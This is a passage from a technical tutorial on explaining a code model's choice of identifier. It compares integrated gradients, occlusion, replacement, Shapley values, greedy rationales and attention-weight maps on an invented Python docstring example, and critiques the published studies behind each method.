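For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a zero vector at every position. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. They acknowledge that this baseline does not correspond to any valid text. Bau Lab lists alternatives that include the embedding of a padding token or a mask token. A left-to-right code model usually has no mask token, and its padding token may have received little training, so neither can be assumed to be neutral. *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond* (2021), which applies integrated gradients to source code, calls for a baseline suited to each model and task.

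In code, the baseline can also be a placeholder name, which keeps the input close to a real program. Suppose the analyst replaces only the docstring's `size` with `item`. In the invented figures used earlier, this lowers the logit difference between `files` and `last` from 1 to −1. Every other token has the same embedding in both inputs, so $e_i - e'_i = 0$ and its score is exactly zero. The docstring's `size` therefore receives the full change of 2.

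With a zero baseline, the scores explain why the model favours `files` given this prompt rather than no content, while with the placeholder they explain why it does so when the docstring contains `size` rather than `item`. The definition's `files` scores zero in the second table even though it is the only place where the answer occurs. Since only one token differs, completeness requires its score to equal the difference in the model's output between the two prompts, so the analyst could get the same number by running the model on both, without gradients.

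Gradients are useful when several names differ between the two inputs, because they divide the total change among those names. The choice of names to replace can still make the scores misleading. If `item` replaces `size` in both the definition and the docstring, the two lists still match and the model should still predict `files`. The scores of the two occurrences must then sum to roughly zero, for example 0.8 and −0.8, even though the model may rely on the match between them. The placeholder must also split into as many tokens as the original name, or the positions in the two inputs will not line up.

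### Checking the number of steps

A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points. Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at the end of each step:

$$S_i \approx (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\Big(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2,3)$, the two scores then sum to $6(1 + 1/m)$. One step gives 12, the same as input times gradient. Twenty steps give 6.3 and 300 steps give 6.02. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives exactly 6 for this function with any number of steps, but it will not be exact for a real network.

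Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5 percent of the true change, $F(e) - F(e')$, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise comparing the two values and adding steps if they are not close. When the change is near zero, as it may be after consistent renaming, a percentage error is meaningless, and it is better to compare the absolute error with the individual scores.

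Normalization can make the integral from a zero baseline hard to approximate. If the first layer normalizes the token embedding alone, halving the embedding hardly changes the input to attention. Much of the change in the target may then happen very close to zero, between the first few integration points, so the approximation can miss it. The sum check can expose this error, but it can't show that the baseline was sensible, because an exact integral passes for any baseline.

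Memory and computation also limit the use of integrated gradients. *ICE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations, leaves the method out for models with 7 billion or more parameters because of memory, although Achtibat and colleagues ran it on a model with 7 billion. Memory doesn't have to grow with the number of steps, since they can run one after another, but each step still requires a backward pass.

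### Norm or signed sum

Integrated gradients produces $d$ numbers for each token, one for each component of its embedding. Adding them into a single score preserves both the sign and completeness, which taking their L2 norm does not.

Signed sums and norms can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose two tokens have the component scores $(0.9, -0.8, 0.1)$ and $(0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. Their signed sums are 0.2 and 0.6, but their norms are about 1.21 and 0.37. The first token has the smaller sum because its large effects nearly cancel, while the second token's small effects all favour the predicted name.

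The signed sum is the better default for explaining why the model chose `files` over `last`. With the same baseline, subtracting the signed-sum scores for the logit of `last` from those for the logit of `files` also gives the scores for the logit difference. This does not hold for norms. A norm is still worth showing beside the sum, because a high norm with a sum near zero shows that positive and negative terms cancelled.

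### An attribution table for the running prompt

The table below shows integrated gradients scores for the unfinished docstring, with a zero vector at every position as the baseline. The target is the logit of `files` minus the logit of `last`. All the numbers are invented. The target is 1.0 for the real prompt and −0.5 for the baseline, so the signed scores should sum to 1.5. A row that covers several tokens shows the sum of their scores.

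| Tokens | Signed sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| `def f(` | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| `self` and the comma after it | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| `load` in the definition and the comma after it | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| `size` in the definition | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| The comma after `size` | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| `files` in the definition | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The comma after `files` | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| `last` in the definition | −0.75 | 0.75 |
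| `):`, the opening quotes and "document string example" | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The first two `:param` markers and the colons after the names | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| `load` in the docstring | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| "performance analysis" | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| `size` in the docstring | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| "pattern design" | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| The final `:param` | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| **Total** | **1.50** | |

The signed scores sum to 1.50, so the integration is accurate enough for us to interpret them. `def f(` and `self` have almost no effect on the choice between the two names, and neither do `load` in the definition and its comma.

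`size` in the definition scores 0.35 and the comma after it scores 0.25. If an early head copies information about `size` to the comma's position, input attribution still attributes that information to `size`, because it came from that token's embedding. The 0.25 is for the comma's own embedding, which may, for example, help a later head detect the end of an argument. Its contribution would then be multiplied by the information about `size`.

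`files` scores 0.85 and `last` scores −0.75. Each name appears once in the definition, and that occurrence makes the name easier for the model to copy. The negative score means that `last` lowers the logit difference, which it can do by raising its own logit without lowering that of `files`. These large scores show that the model uses the list of arguments, but do little to explain why it prefers the earlier name. The comma between the two names scores −0.05, which is too small to interpret.

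The quotes and the opening words of the docstring contribute 0.04, and the earlier `:param` markers and colons contribute 0.10. If this model worked mainly by counting `:param` lines, those markers would probably score higher. `load` in the docstring and "performance analysis" also contribute little.

`size` scores 0.60 in the docstring, the highest score outside the two rival names, and 0.35 in the definition. These scores are consistent with the model finding the last documented name in the definition and predicting the argument after it. But they would look much the same if each occurrence of `size` supported `files` separately, so they don't show that the model matches one occurrence to the other.

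"pattern design" scores −0.12 for no obvious reason. The score could reflect an association in the training data, or it could be an artefact of the integration path passing through embeddings that correspond to no token. If the sum check had been off by 0.2, integration error alone could explain it. Before interpreting such a score, an analyst should check whether it persists with more integration steps and a different baseline.

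The final `:param` has the highest norm, 0.90, but a signed sum of only 0.05. It strongly affects the prediction, but mostly by raising the logits of `files` and `last` together, and this shared increase cancels out in the logit difference.

A coloured display can hide most of these distinctions. *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, for instance, ranks the tokens and highlights the top 60 percent. In a prompt this short, that method would highlight many tokens with tiny scores and give a token scoring 0.05 the same colour as one scoring 0.85.

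### Integrated gradients for in-context learning

Some of the evidence for integrated gradients in language models comes from in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. In *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper, Datta, Wang and colleagues report that the scores reliably reflect the influence of individual examples. Later examples generally received higher scores, and methods that do not use gradients showed the same bias. The researchers also found that some prompt formats suit the method better than others.

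The abstract describes no code task and gives no model names or effect sizes. An example in a prompt is a much larger unit than a comma or a name, so success there does not guarantee accurate scores within one function definition. The position effect may partly explain the higher score of the docstring's `size` in the table above, since it comes later than the definition's. Changing the order of the arguments would help separate the effect of position from that of role.

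### Adding second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that first derivatives miss too much in models that generate text from left to right. Their score for token $i$ combines three quantities:

$$S_i^{\text{HETA}} = M_i\,(\beta\, C_i + \gamma\, D_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the information flow to the prediction, estimated from attention weights and the sizes of value vectors. $C_i$ measures curvature, using second derivatives of the predicted token's log-probability. $D_i$ measures how far masking the token shifts the whole next-token distribution. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are set to 0.5. No part of the score can be negative, so it cannot show whether a token supports `files` or `last`.

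One of their motivating examples is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(0,0)$, where the function is flat, so the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(-1,-1)$ also gives zero, but the function is zero at both points, so there is no change to attribute. The second derivatives are zero too, so curvature does not solve this example.

The two versions of the curvature term give different scores for the product $x_1 x_2$. The product's second derivative with respect to either input alone is 0, while its mixed derivative is 1. The formula in the main text uses only the derivatives within a token's own embedding, so it would give both inputs a curvature score of 0. The definition in the appendix includes the mixed derivatives and gives each input a score of 1. Only the appendix definition can detect a pure interaction between two tokens, such as a match between two occurrences of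 `size`.

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA against nine other methods, including integrated gradients, on Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-J-6B, Phi-3-Medium (14B) and Llama-3.1-70B. The three benchmarks covered long-range word associations, questions about stories, and biographies. One of their measures, Soft-NC, is how far the output distribution shifts when the input is perturbed according to the attribution scores. With GPT-J on the word-association benchmark, HETA scored 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the next-best method and 1.87 for integrated gradients. With Llama-3.1-70B on the same benchmark, HETA scored 9.9 and integrated gradients 0.13. HETA's attribution scores are partly based on the effect of masking a token, which probably helps it on a test that uses perturbation.

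They also built 2,000 passages by joining part of a story to a science text that answers a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant tokens. The measure is the share of attribution on selected tokens in the science text minus the share on selected tokens in the story. On GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80 and integrated gradients −0.34. Attribution scores are defined as never negative and summing to one, so this difference cannot exceed 1, and the published figures must use some other scale. They support HETA's ranking at most, not the size of its lead.

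All of these benchmarks use ordinary English text, with no code. HETA also requires a lot of computing resources. To run it on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, Pramanik and colleagues approximated the second derivatives within windows of 512 tokens, and for the 70-billion-parameter model they computed them only in the last six layers. A name's definition and its use a thousand lines later would not fit in one such window.

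## Scoring input tokens by removing or replacing them

A gradient predicts how the target would respond to a change in the input. An analyst can also measure the response by removing or replacing an input token, running the model again, and recording how far the target's probability falls. This score is easy to interpret and needs only the model's output probabilities. However, each score takes extra model calls, and different edits to the same token can give different scores.

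### Removing one token at a time

Occlusion runs the model on the full prompt and then once for each token, with that token missing:

$$S_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

A prompt of $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ calls, so the running example, with about 40 tokens, takes about 41. A token can be made "missing" by deleting it or by setting its embedding to zero. Deleting it shortens the prompt and moves every later token one place to the left. Setting its embedding to zero, as Yin and Neubig did for their contrastive scores, keeps the positions but gives the model a vector that belongs to no token.

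Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, used deletion to study models that turn building regulations into Python scripts. They removed one word of the regulation at a time, skipping common words such as "the", and scored each word by how much the log-probability of the whole script fell. On 79 regulations, they compared three ways of fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters: training all the weights, training small added matrices (LoRA), and training such matrices on a copy of the model with 4-bit weights (QLoRA). The average cosine similarity between the score patterns, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, was 0.45 between LoRA and QLoRA and 0.29 between either of them and full fine-tuning.

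Shi and colleagues also compared models of 3, 7 and 22 billion parameters on 15 regulations. The similarity between the smallest and the largest was 0.16. In a rule about headroom in car parks, "2.2 metres" scored high only with the largest model. But the three models come from two families, LLaMA and Mistral, so size isn't the only difference between them. The study also doesn't report the similarity between two training runs of the same kind, so it is hard to judge how low 0.29 is. Shi and colleagues warn that the scores do not measure correctness.

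The log-probability of a whole script is too broad a target for explaining one identifier, because an input word that determines the identifier may score no higher than one that slightly affects the layout of every line. The same model calls also produce a log-probability for each output token, so the analyst can use only those for the identifier's tokens without extra model calls.

### Replacing tokens with plausible ones

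A prompt with a hole in it differs from the text the model saw in training, and the target may fall partly for that reason. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace tokens with plausible alternatives instead. Their method starts from random scores and repeats four steps:

1. Pick 30 percent of the prompt's tokens at random.
2. Replace them with the predictions of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in blanks.
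3. Measure $\Delta p$, the fall in the target token's probability.
4. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the score of every replaced token and subtract it from the score of every other token.

A softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. Suppose one round of replacements lowers the probability of `files` from 0.7 to 0.2. Then $\Delta p$ is 0.5, every replaced token gains $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and every other token loses 1.1. Irrelevant tokens replaced in that round gain as much as the important ones, so it takes many random rounds to tell them apart. The method stops when the target is still among the model's top three predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70 percent of tokens with the lowest scores. Each round runs the code model once to measure $\Delta p$ and once to check this condition, in addition to running RoBERTa. The number of rounds, and therefore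 the total computation, isn't known in advance.

Zhao and Shan tested six GPT and OPT models, with about 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on three sets of English prompts. They report that their method gave more faithful scores than seven others, including integrated gradients.

For code, I would exclude the original name from the replacements. RoBERTa fills a blank using the text on both sides, so if `size` appears elsewhere in the prompt, it may well put `size` back, and the edit then changes nothing. The stopping rule is also too lenient for choosing between names, because `files` and `last` can both be in the top three long before the scores show which input tokens favor one over the other. I would require `files` to rank first and replace its probability with $p(\texttt{files}) / (p(\texttt{files}) + p(\texttt{last}))$, which also lies between 0 and 1, as the update formula requires.

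### A name that occurs twice

Suppose the function body below the cursor contains `open(files)`, so the answer, `files`, occurs both there and in the definition. Let the target be 1 if the model predicts `files` and 0 if it doesn't. If either occurrence is enough for the model to predict `files`, deleting only one doesn't change the target, so both score 0 under occlusion. Judging by these scores, neither occurrence would seem to matter, although deleting both would stop the model from predicting `files`.

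A model may need both occurrences of a name, for example because it matches `size` in the docstring with `size` in the definition. Deleting either one then lowers the target's probability from 1 to 0, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the effect of deleting both.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, always add up to the right total. They imagine adding the tokens to an empty prompt one by one, record how much each token changes the target when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. This is the averaging method that Sundararajan and colleagues compared with integrated gradients. For a set $N$ of $n$ tokens, the formula is

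$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

Two tokens can be added in two orders. If either occurrence is enough, the first added gets 1 and the second gets 0. If both are needed, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Averaged over the two orders, each occurrence gets 0.5 in both cases, so Shapley values can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

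| | Either suffices | Both needed | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target with neither, one and both | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Occlusion scores | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row does separate them. It is the target with both occurrences, minus the target with only the first, minus the target with only the second, plus the target with neither. Computing it takes four model calls for a name that occurs twice, and I think an attribution table should print it beside the two scores.

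### Shapley values for larger pieces of a prompt

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ tokens takes $2^n$ model calls, one for every subset of the tokens. For 40 tokens, that is about a trillion calls. Even the 15 rows of the integrated gradients table, each treated as one unit, would take 32,768. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, runs the model on only a sample of these subsets. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, say it needs about $2n + 2048$ calls, or 3,048 for a prompt of 500 tokens.

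Grouping the tokens reduces the computation much further. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 200-token prompt split into 8 parts, which have only 256 subsets. Its tool, FeatureSHAP, divides an English task description into phrases with the help of GPT-4.1-mini, and divides source code into a function's signature and its top-level statements. It deletes combinations of these parts, generates a new output with the model each time, and measures how similar that output is to the original. For generated code, it uses CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and data flow.

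To test the tool, they inserted a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, into programming prompts and checked how much credit it received. They used Qwen2.5-Coder in three sizes and GPT-4.1-nano, and kept only the prompts for which the insertion left the output unchanged. Out of a total credit of 1 per prompt, the inserted sentence received 0.01 to 0.05 on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 under random scoring.

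This test is easier than it looks because it includes only prompts whose output stayed the same after the sentence was inserted. Deleting the sentence restores a prompt with the same output, so plain occlusion would always give the sentence exactly 0 credit. In a harder version, the inserted text came from another programming prompt, and FeatureSHAP gave this text an average credit of 0.009 to 0.035. GPT-5-mini, which assigned credit only by reading the prompt and the output, gave it 0.014 to 0.031. A method can evidently score well on this test without measuring the model it explains.

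It is also unclear how close these scores are to true Shapley values. Vitale and colleagues excluded prompts with more than 12 parts to keep exact calculation feasible, yet they report a sampling ratio of 0, which they define as the share of combinations the tool samples. They also caution that Shapley values may artificially spread credit between correlated parts of a program, such as a docstring and a signature.

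In their survey, 37 people familiar with AI coding tools rated six explanations, with a median of 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The faithfulness question asked whether the most highlighted parts mattered most to the output. Participants could judge this only by what they thought should matter, so the rating shows that they found the explanations plausible.

FeatureSHAP explains a whole output. To explain one name, the analyst can keep FeatureSHAP's grouping but use the logit difference between the name and its foil as the target. This also avoids generating and comparing new programs.

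### Greedy rationales

A different approach is to look for the smallest set of tokens from which the model still makes the same prediction. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Deng and colleagues, 2021) calls this set the best rationale and approximates it, because finding it exactly is NP-hard. The algorithm starts with no context and adds one token at a time, always choosing the one that gives the target the highest probability, until the target is the model's top prediction.

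In one example, GPT-2 can predict "constitutionality" in a sentence about the death penalty from only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". With 40 context tokens, finding a five-token rationale takes $40 + 39 + 38 + 37 + 36 = 190$ model calls, but each call takes little compute because the model reads at most five tokens.

If either occurrence of `files` is enough for the prediction, the algorithm adds one, stops, and leaves out the other. If the prediction requires both occurrences of `size`, neither raises the probability alone, so the algorithm may first add several less useful tokens. It never removes them, so the final rationale may be longer than necessary.

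Models also behave oddly on such fragments. When GPT-2 is given only the word "the", anywhere but in the first position, its top prediction for the next word is again "the". Vafa and colleagues solve this by fine-tuning the model on texts with randomly missing words. Zhao and Shan object that the rationale may then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original. They also point out that a rationale only includes or excludes each token, without grading its importance.

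Khati and colleagues applied greedy rationales to code in a framework called CodeQ. They fine-tuned codeparrot-small, a Python model with 110 million parameters, on inputs with half of the words missing. They then generated 30 outputs for each of 400 prompts, which contained different mixtures of docstring, signature and function body. For one predicted `else`, the rationale included `if` but also `self`, `context`, an equals sign and a line break. To make 12,000 such rationales readable, Khati and colleagues assigned each token to a category, such as loops, punctuation or identifiers, and counted how often each category occurred in a rationale.

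They conclude that the model prefers shallow syntactic cues to program logic. Their counts support this only weakly, because the counts do not correct for how common each category is in the prompts. For prompts with a signature and a partial body, identifiers occurred about 69,300 times, just as often as the category they call structural, while loops occurred about 260 times. But names are much more common than loops in code generally.

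Khati and colleagues also argue that the categories reveal real structure because entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, fell by 46 to 52 percent when they grouped the tokens. But merging outcomes never raises entropy, so an arbitrary grouping could also lower it. They also report an entropy of about 9.9 bits, but a distribution over the 30 categories they list can have at most 4.9, so the figure must describe some finer division.

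In their more informative user study, 37 students and researchers saw ten outputs, half of them Python completions and half Java tests, and chose the input tokens they thought were responsible for selected parts. The overlap between participants' choices and the model's rationales, measured as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in either set, averaged 0.074 for completions and 0.306 for tests. For comparison, two sets of seven tokens with one in common would score about 0.077. However, eight of the ten outputs were wrong, and people may find it especially hard to guess what led a model to a mistake. Low overlap also doesn't show that the rationales are unfaithful, since the model may use tokens that a programmer would ignore.

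### Sufficient and necessary names

A set of tokens can be enough for a prediction on its own yet have little effect on it in the full program. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) give an example in *WheaCha*, using a model that predicts a method's name from its body. The model predicts the right name, `addItem`, from the statement `log("Add item;")` alone, but deleting that statement from the method barely changes the probabilities. *WheaCha* therefore looks for the smallest piece of code that produces the same prediction on its own and changes the prediction when removed from the program. In the example, that piece is `mItems.add()`.

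The search first tries single statements, then pairs, and so on. It then deletes parts of the statements it has found, or replaces a name in them with a word outside the model's vocabulary. For example, replacing `bar` in `foo.bar` shows whether the model uses that name or just the presence of a field access. Current tokenizers can usually build any name from subtokens, so the analyst can no longer use an out-of-vocabulary word and has to choose a real name as the replacement.

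Wang and colleagues studied four models, among them code2vec and CodeBERT, on tasks such as naming methods and detecting misused variables. The pieces of code that decided a prediction averaged 6 to 10 tokens, and in 49 to 78 percent of cases they consisted only of isolated identifiers. To check that such fragments were not just confusing the models, the researchers retrained the models on similar fragments, with labels checked by students and paid developers. When they repeated the search on the retrained models, it found the same pieces in at least 92 percent of programs. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the two tests remain useful.

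If a name occurs twice, the analyst should test each occurrence separately, because the pair passes both tests whether the model needs one occurrence or both. If the model needs only one, each occurrence is sufficient but not necessary. If it needs both, each is necessary but not sufficient.

### What an edit does to a program

Deleting a token from code can make it invalid, whereas deleting a word from an English sentence usually leaves it readable. In the running example, deleting `size` from the definition leaves `load, , files`, which is a syntax error in Python. The model still returns probabilities, but the target's probability may fall because of the broken syntax rather than the loss of `size`. Deleting the comma as well leaves a valid definition, but the docstring then describes an argument that no longer exists.

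Replacing one occurrence of an identifier keeps the syntax valid but can introduce a bug. If `files` becomes `paths` in the definition while the body still contains `open(files)`, the function uses an undefined name, unless `files` also exists outside the function. Consistent renaming replaces every occurrence with the same new name, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021) explained classifiers that flag risky code changes, such as those that may slow a program down. Their method hides a few tokens, uses a fill-in-the-blank model to generate replacements, and searches for a small edit that reverses the classifier's prediction. They chose consistent renaming after interviewing three software engineers at Facebook, who found it neither useful nor plausible to change, say, a class name in an import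 statement but nowhere else.

The researchers compared replacement with deletion on 11 code changes for which experts had written down their reasons. A method won if its explanation matched the expert's reasons or, when both methods matched, if its explanation was shorter. Replacement won or tied on 10 changes and deletion on 2. Deletion found no explanation for 4 of the changes. The sample is small, and two of the researchers judged the matches themselves.

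Cito and colleagues wanted explanations that a code reviewer could act on. An analyst who wants to know how a model uses a name also needs the inconsistent edits, because comparing them with consistent renaming can show whether the model matches the name's occurrences. We could not tell this for `size` from the integrated gradients table. The next table gives the logit of `files` minus the logit of `last` for two imaginary models. One model matches the name in the docstring with the name in the definition, and in the other each occurrence of `size` separately supports `files`.

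| Name in the definition | Name in the docstring | Model that matches | Model that adds separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `size` | `size` | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| `size` | `item` | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| `item` | `size` | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| `item` | `item` | 0.9 | −2.6 |

The two models respond identically when only one name changes. Changing both names to the same new one distinguishes the models, because the names match again but both occurrences of the original word are gone.

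The predicted name can also be replaced. If `files` becomes `paths` in the definition, the target becomes the logit of `paths` minus the logit of `last`. A model that takes the next argument from the list should predict `paths`. If it no longer prefers `paths` to `last`, it probably relied on associations with the word "files".

When an identifier is renamed, the new name must not already be in use, and if it is an argument, callers that pass it by name need the same change. A refactoring tool may rename the code without updating the docstring, which makes the renaming inconsistent. The new name should also have the same number of subtokens as the old one, since the TokDrift results suggest that even a strong model can be sensitive to how a name is split.

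### Choosing an edit

Each edit answers a different question about the same name.

| Edit | Question |
|---|---|
| Rename every occurrence | Does the prediction depend on how the name is spelled? |
| Replace one occurrence | Does it depend on having this name in this place? |
| Delete one occurrence | Does it depend on having anything in this place? |
| Replace or delete all combinations of occurrences | Can one occurrence stand in for another, or do they work together? |
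| Keep only a few tokens | Are these tokens enough? |

For an identifier with a suitable foil, I suggest this order:

1. Rename the name consistently, using several new names, because any single one brings associations of its own. If the logit difference hardly moves, spelling matters little.
2. Replace each occurrence on its own with the same new names. This shows which places matter while keeping the syntax intact.
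3. If the name occurs two or three times, run every combination, which takes four or eight calls for each new name, and compute the interactions. With many more occurrences, group them or estimate Shapley values from a sample.
4. Delete only whole units, such as an argument with its comma or a docstring line with its description. If a deletion has a large effect but a replacement does not, the model probably needs something in that place but not that particular name.
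5. Search for a greedy rationale only if the model makes sensible predictions from fragments. Then delete the rationale from the full prompt, to check that the model needs it there.

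## Reading attention weights

The model computes attention weights with every prediction, so reading them doesn't require running it again, as replacing a name does. Each weight measures only how much one head at one position draws from another position. A large weight can have a small effect on the predicted name, so a map of the weights may not show which tokens matter most, although it looks like a table of token importance.

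### Making a map for one name

Every attention head produces a matrix with one row for each position that receives information and one column for each position that supplies it. To explain `files` in the running example, the analyst needs the row for the final `param`, where the model makes the prediction.

The analyst must then choose a layer and a head. CodeGen-2.7B, an early open code model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there are 1,024 rows of attention weights for one predicted name. A map that shows them separately has a row for each head and a column for each token in the prompt.

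If a name in the prompt is split into subtokens, the analyst should add up the subtokens' weights. A head that gives 0.3 to each half of `max_len` gives the whole name 0.6. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, average the weights instead, which would give the name 0.3. Averaging puts long names at a disadvantage.

A predicted name with several subtokens has one row of attention weights per subtoken. To study the choice between `max_len` and `max_size`, the analyst needs the row at `max`.

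### What averaging hides

Many displays average the heads to avoid showing hundreds of lines. The table below gives invented weights for four heads at the final `param`.

| Head | `def` | `files` in the definition | `last` | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
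| **Average** | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

One head concentrates on `files`, another on `last`, and the other two have almost no effect. Averaging their weights makes `def` look like the most important token and makes `files` and `last` look equally important. Four identical heads with weights of 0.47, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.05 would give the same average.

Weights also have no sign. Head C may take information from `last` and use it to lower the logit of `last`, which would raise the probability of `files`, but neither its own row nor the average can show this.

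In a model with 1,024 heads, head A's weight of 0.85 on `files` adds only about 0.0008 to the average. Taking the maximum over heads would preserve the 0.85 but would not show which head it came from, and with so many heads, nearly every token may get a high weight from at least one. Having so many heads also makes it easy to find one that fits a given explanation. An analyst who picks a head because it attends to `files` in one prompt should check that it attends to the right argument in prompts with other names and a different number of arguments.

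### Attention mass

Esmaeili's TokenScope summarises a column of the matrix instead of a row. For token $i$ and head $h$, with $N$ tokens, its attention mass is

$$AM_h(i) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=i+1}^{N} a^{h}_{j,i}$$

Esmaeili defines this as the average attention that a token receives from the tokens generated after it. The formula gives that average only for the first token, because it divides by $N-1$ regardless of the token's position. For example, the third of four tokens has only one token after it, but the formula still divides by 3.

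The effect is visible in a head where each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. With four tokens, token 2 assigns weights of 1/2, token 3 weights of 1/3 and token 4 weights of 1/4.

| Token | Weights received from later tokens | Attention mass | Sum divided by the number of later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1/3, 1/4 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
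| 3 | 1/4 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 4 | none | 0 | undefined |

Token 1 scores more than four times as high as token 3, although the head treats all positions alike. On such a chart, a variable near the top of a function would look more influential than one near the bottom only because it appears earlier.

*Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita et al., 2022) avoids the fixed divisor by leaving out the zeros when averaging a column, so as not to penalise recent tokens. The last column of the table shows that this removes most, but not all, of the bias. Token 1 still scores highest because token 2 can attend to only two positions, so each receives a large share of its attention. Dividing each column sum by the sum an even head would produce removes the remaining bias, and all three tokens then score exactly 1.

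Even after correction, attention mass is better suited to explaining the whole output than a single name. It combines the attention from every later bracket, keyword and comma, whereas the prediction of `files` depends on the computation at one position and the information that earlier layers moved there.

### Attention sinks

The weights in a row must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to put its weight somewhere. This is often the first position, which then acts as an attention sink. In *Cross-lingual Performance of CodeGPT on the Code Completion Task*, a bachelor's thesis about a 124-million-parameter model, Kuo (2023) uses the older term null attention for the weight on the first token and treats it as uninformative.

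Because of the causal mask, the first position can take information only from itself, so its vector is the same for every prompt that begins with the same token. A head at the final `param` that gives 0.9 of its attention to an initial `def` therefore gets no information from that position about the argument names or the docstring.

Some displays drop the first token and rescale the rest, which can make an idle head look selective. If a head gives 0.92 to the first token, `def`, 0.05 to `files` and 0.03 to everything else, rescaling turns the 0.05 into 0.63. A better display keeps the first token in the map and prints its weight. Changes in that weight can matter too. If replacing `size` in the docstring moves a head's weight from `files` to `def`, the replacement has in effect switched the head off.

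Kuo found that null attention in CodeGPT rose with the model's confidence, measured by how early a layer's output could be decoded into the final prediction using a trained decoder called the tuned lens. For each language, Kuo took the ten tokens that the model got right most confidently and the ten that it got wrong most confidently, sampled three files for each token, and examined one head per layer. A plausible explanation is that when the early layers settle a prediction, the later heads have little information to move. Because the sample included confident mistakes, a map dominated by null attention is not evidence that the predicted name is right.

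### How much a head moves

How much a position contributes to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Let $f(x_j) = v_j W_O$ be the value vector at position $j$ after the head's output projection. The size of the contribution from position $j$ to position $t$ is then $a_{t,j} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$, where $a_{t,j}$ is the attention weight.

| Position | Attention weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Length after weighting |
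|---|---|---|---|
| `def` | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| `files` in the definition | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| `last` | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

`def` gets three and a half times the weight of `files` but supplies about a third as much.

Saad and Sharma measured both quantities in CodeBERT, a 12-layer model from 2020 that reads code in both directions, on 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. The special tokens that mark the start and end of the input received more attention than any ordinary kind of token. But after weighting, they contributed less than identifiers did, as one would expect of sinks.

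The researchers then measured how often two strongly linked tokens had the same parent in the program's syntax tree. For the best head in layer 2, the share was 83.4 percent with weighted lengths and 54.8 percent with attention weights. In layer 4, the shares were 76.7 and 38.8 percent. In layer 3, the share was lower with weighted lengths (27.9 percent) than with attention weights (34 percent).

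The cut-off for a strong link may explain part of these differences. Saad and Sharma rescaled the weighted lengths to run from 0 to 1, so the same cut-off can select many more pairs from one kind of map than from the other. A link that follows the syntax tree may not affect any prediction.

Weighted lengths are still better to print, because they correct for attention sinks and small value vectors with little extra computation. But they leave out direction, so they don't show whether a long vector raises the logits of `files` and `last` equally, or whether two long vectors cancel.

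### Mixing across layers

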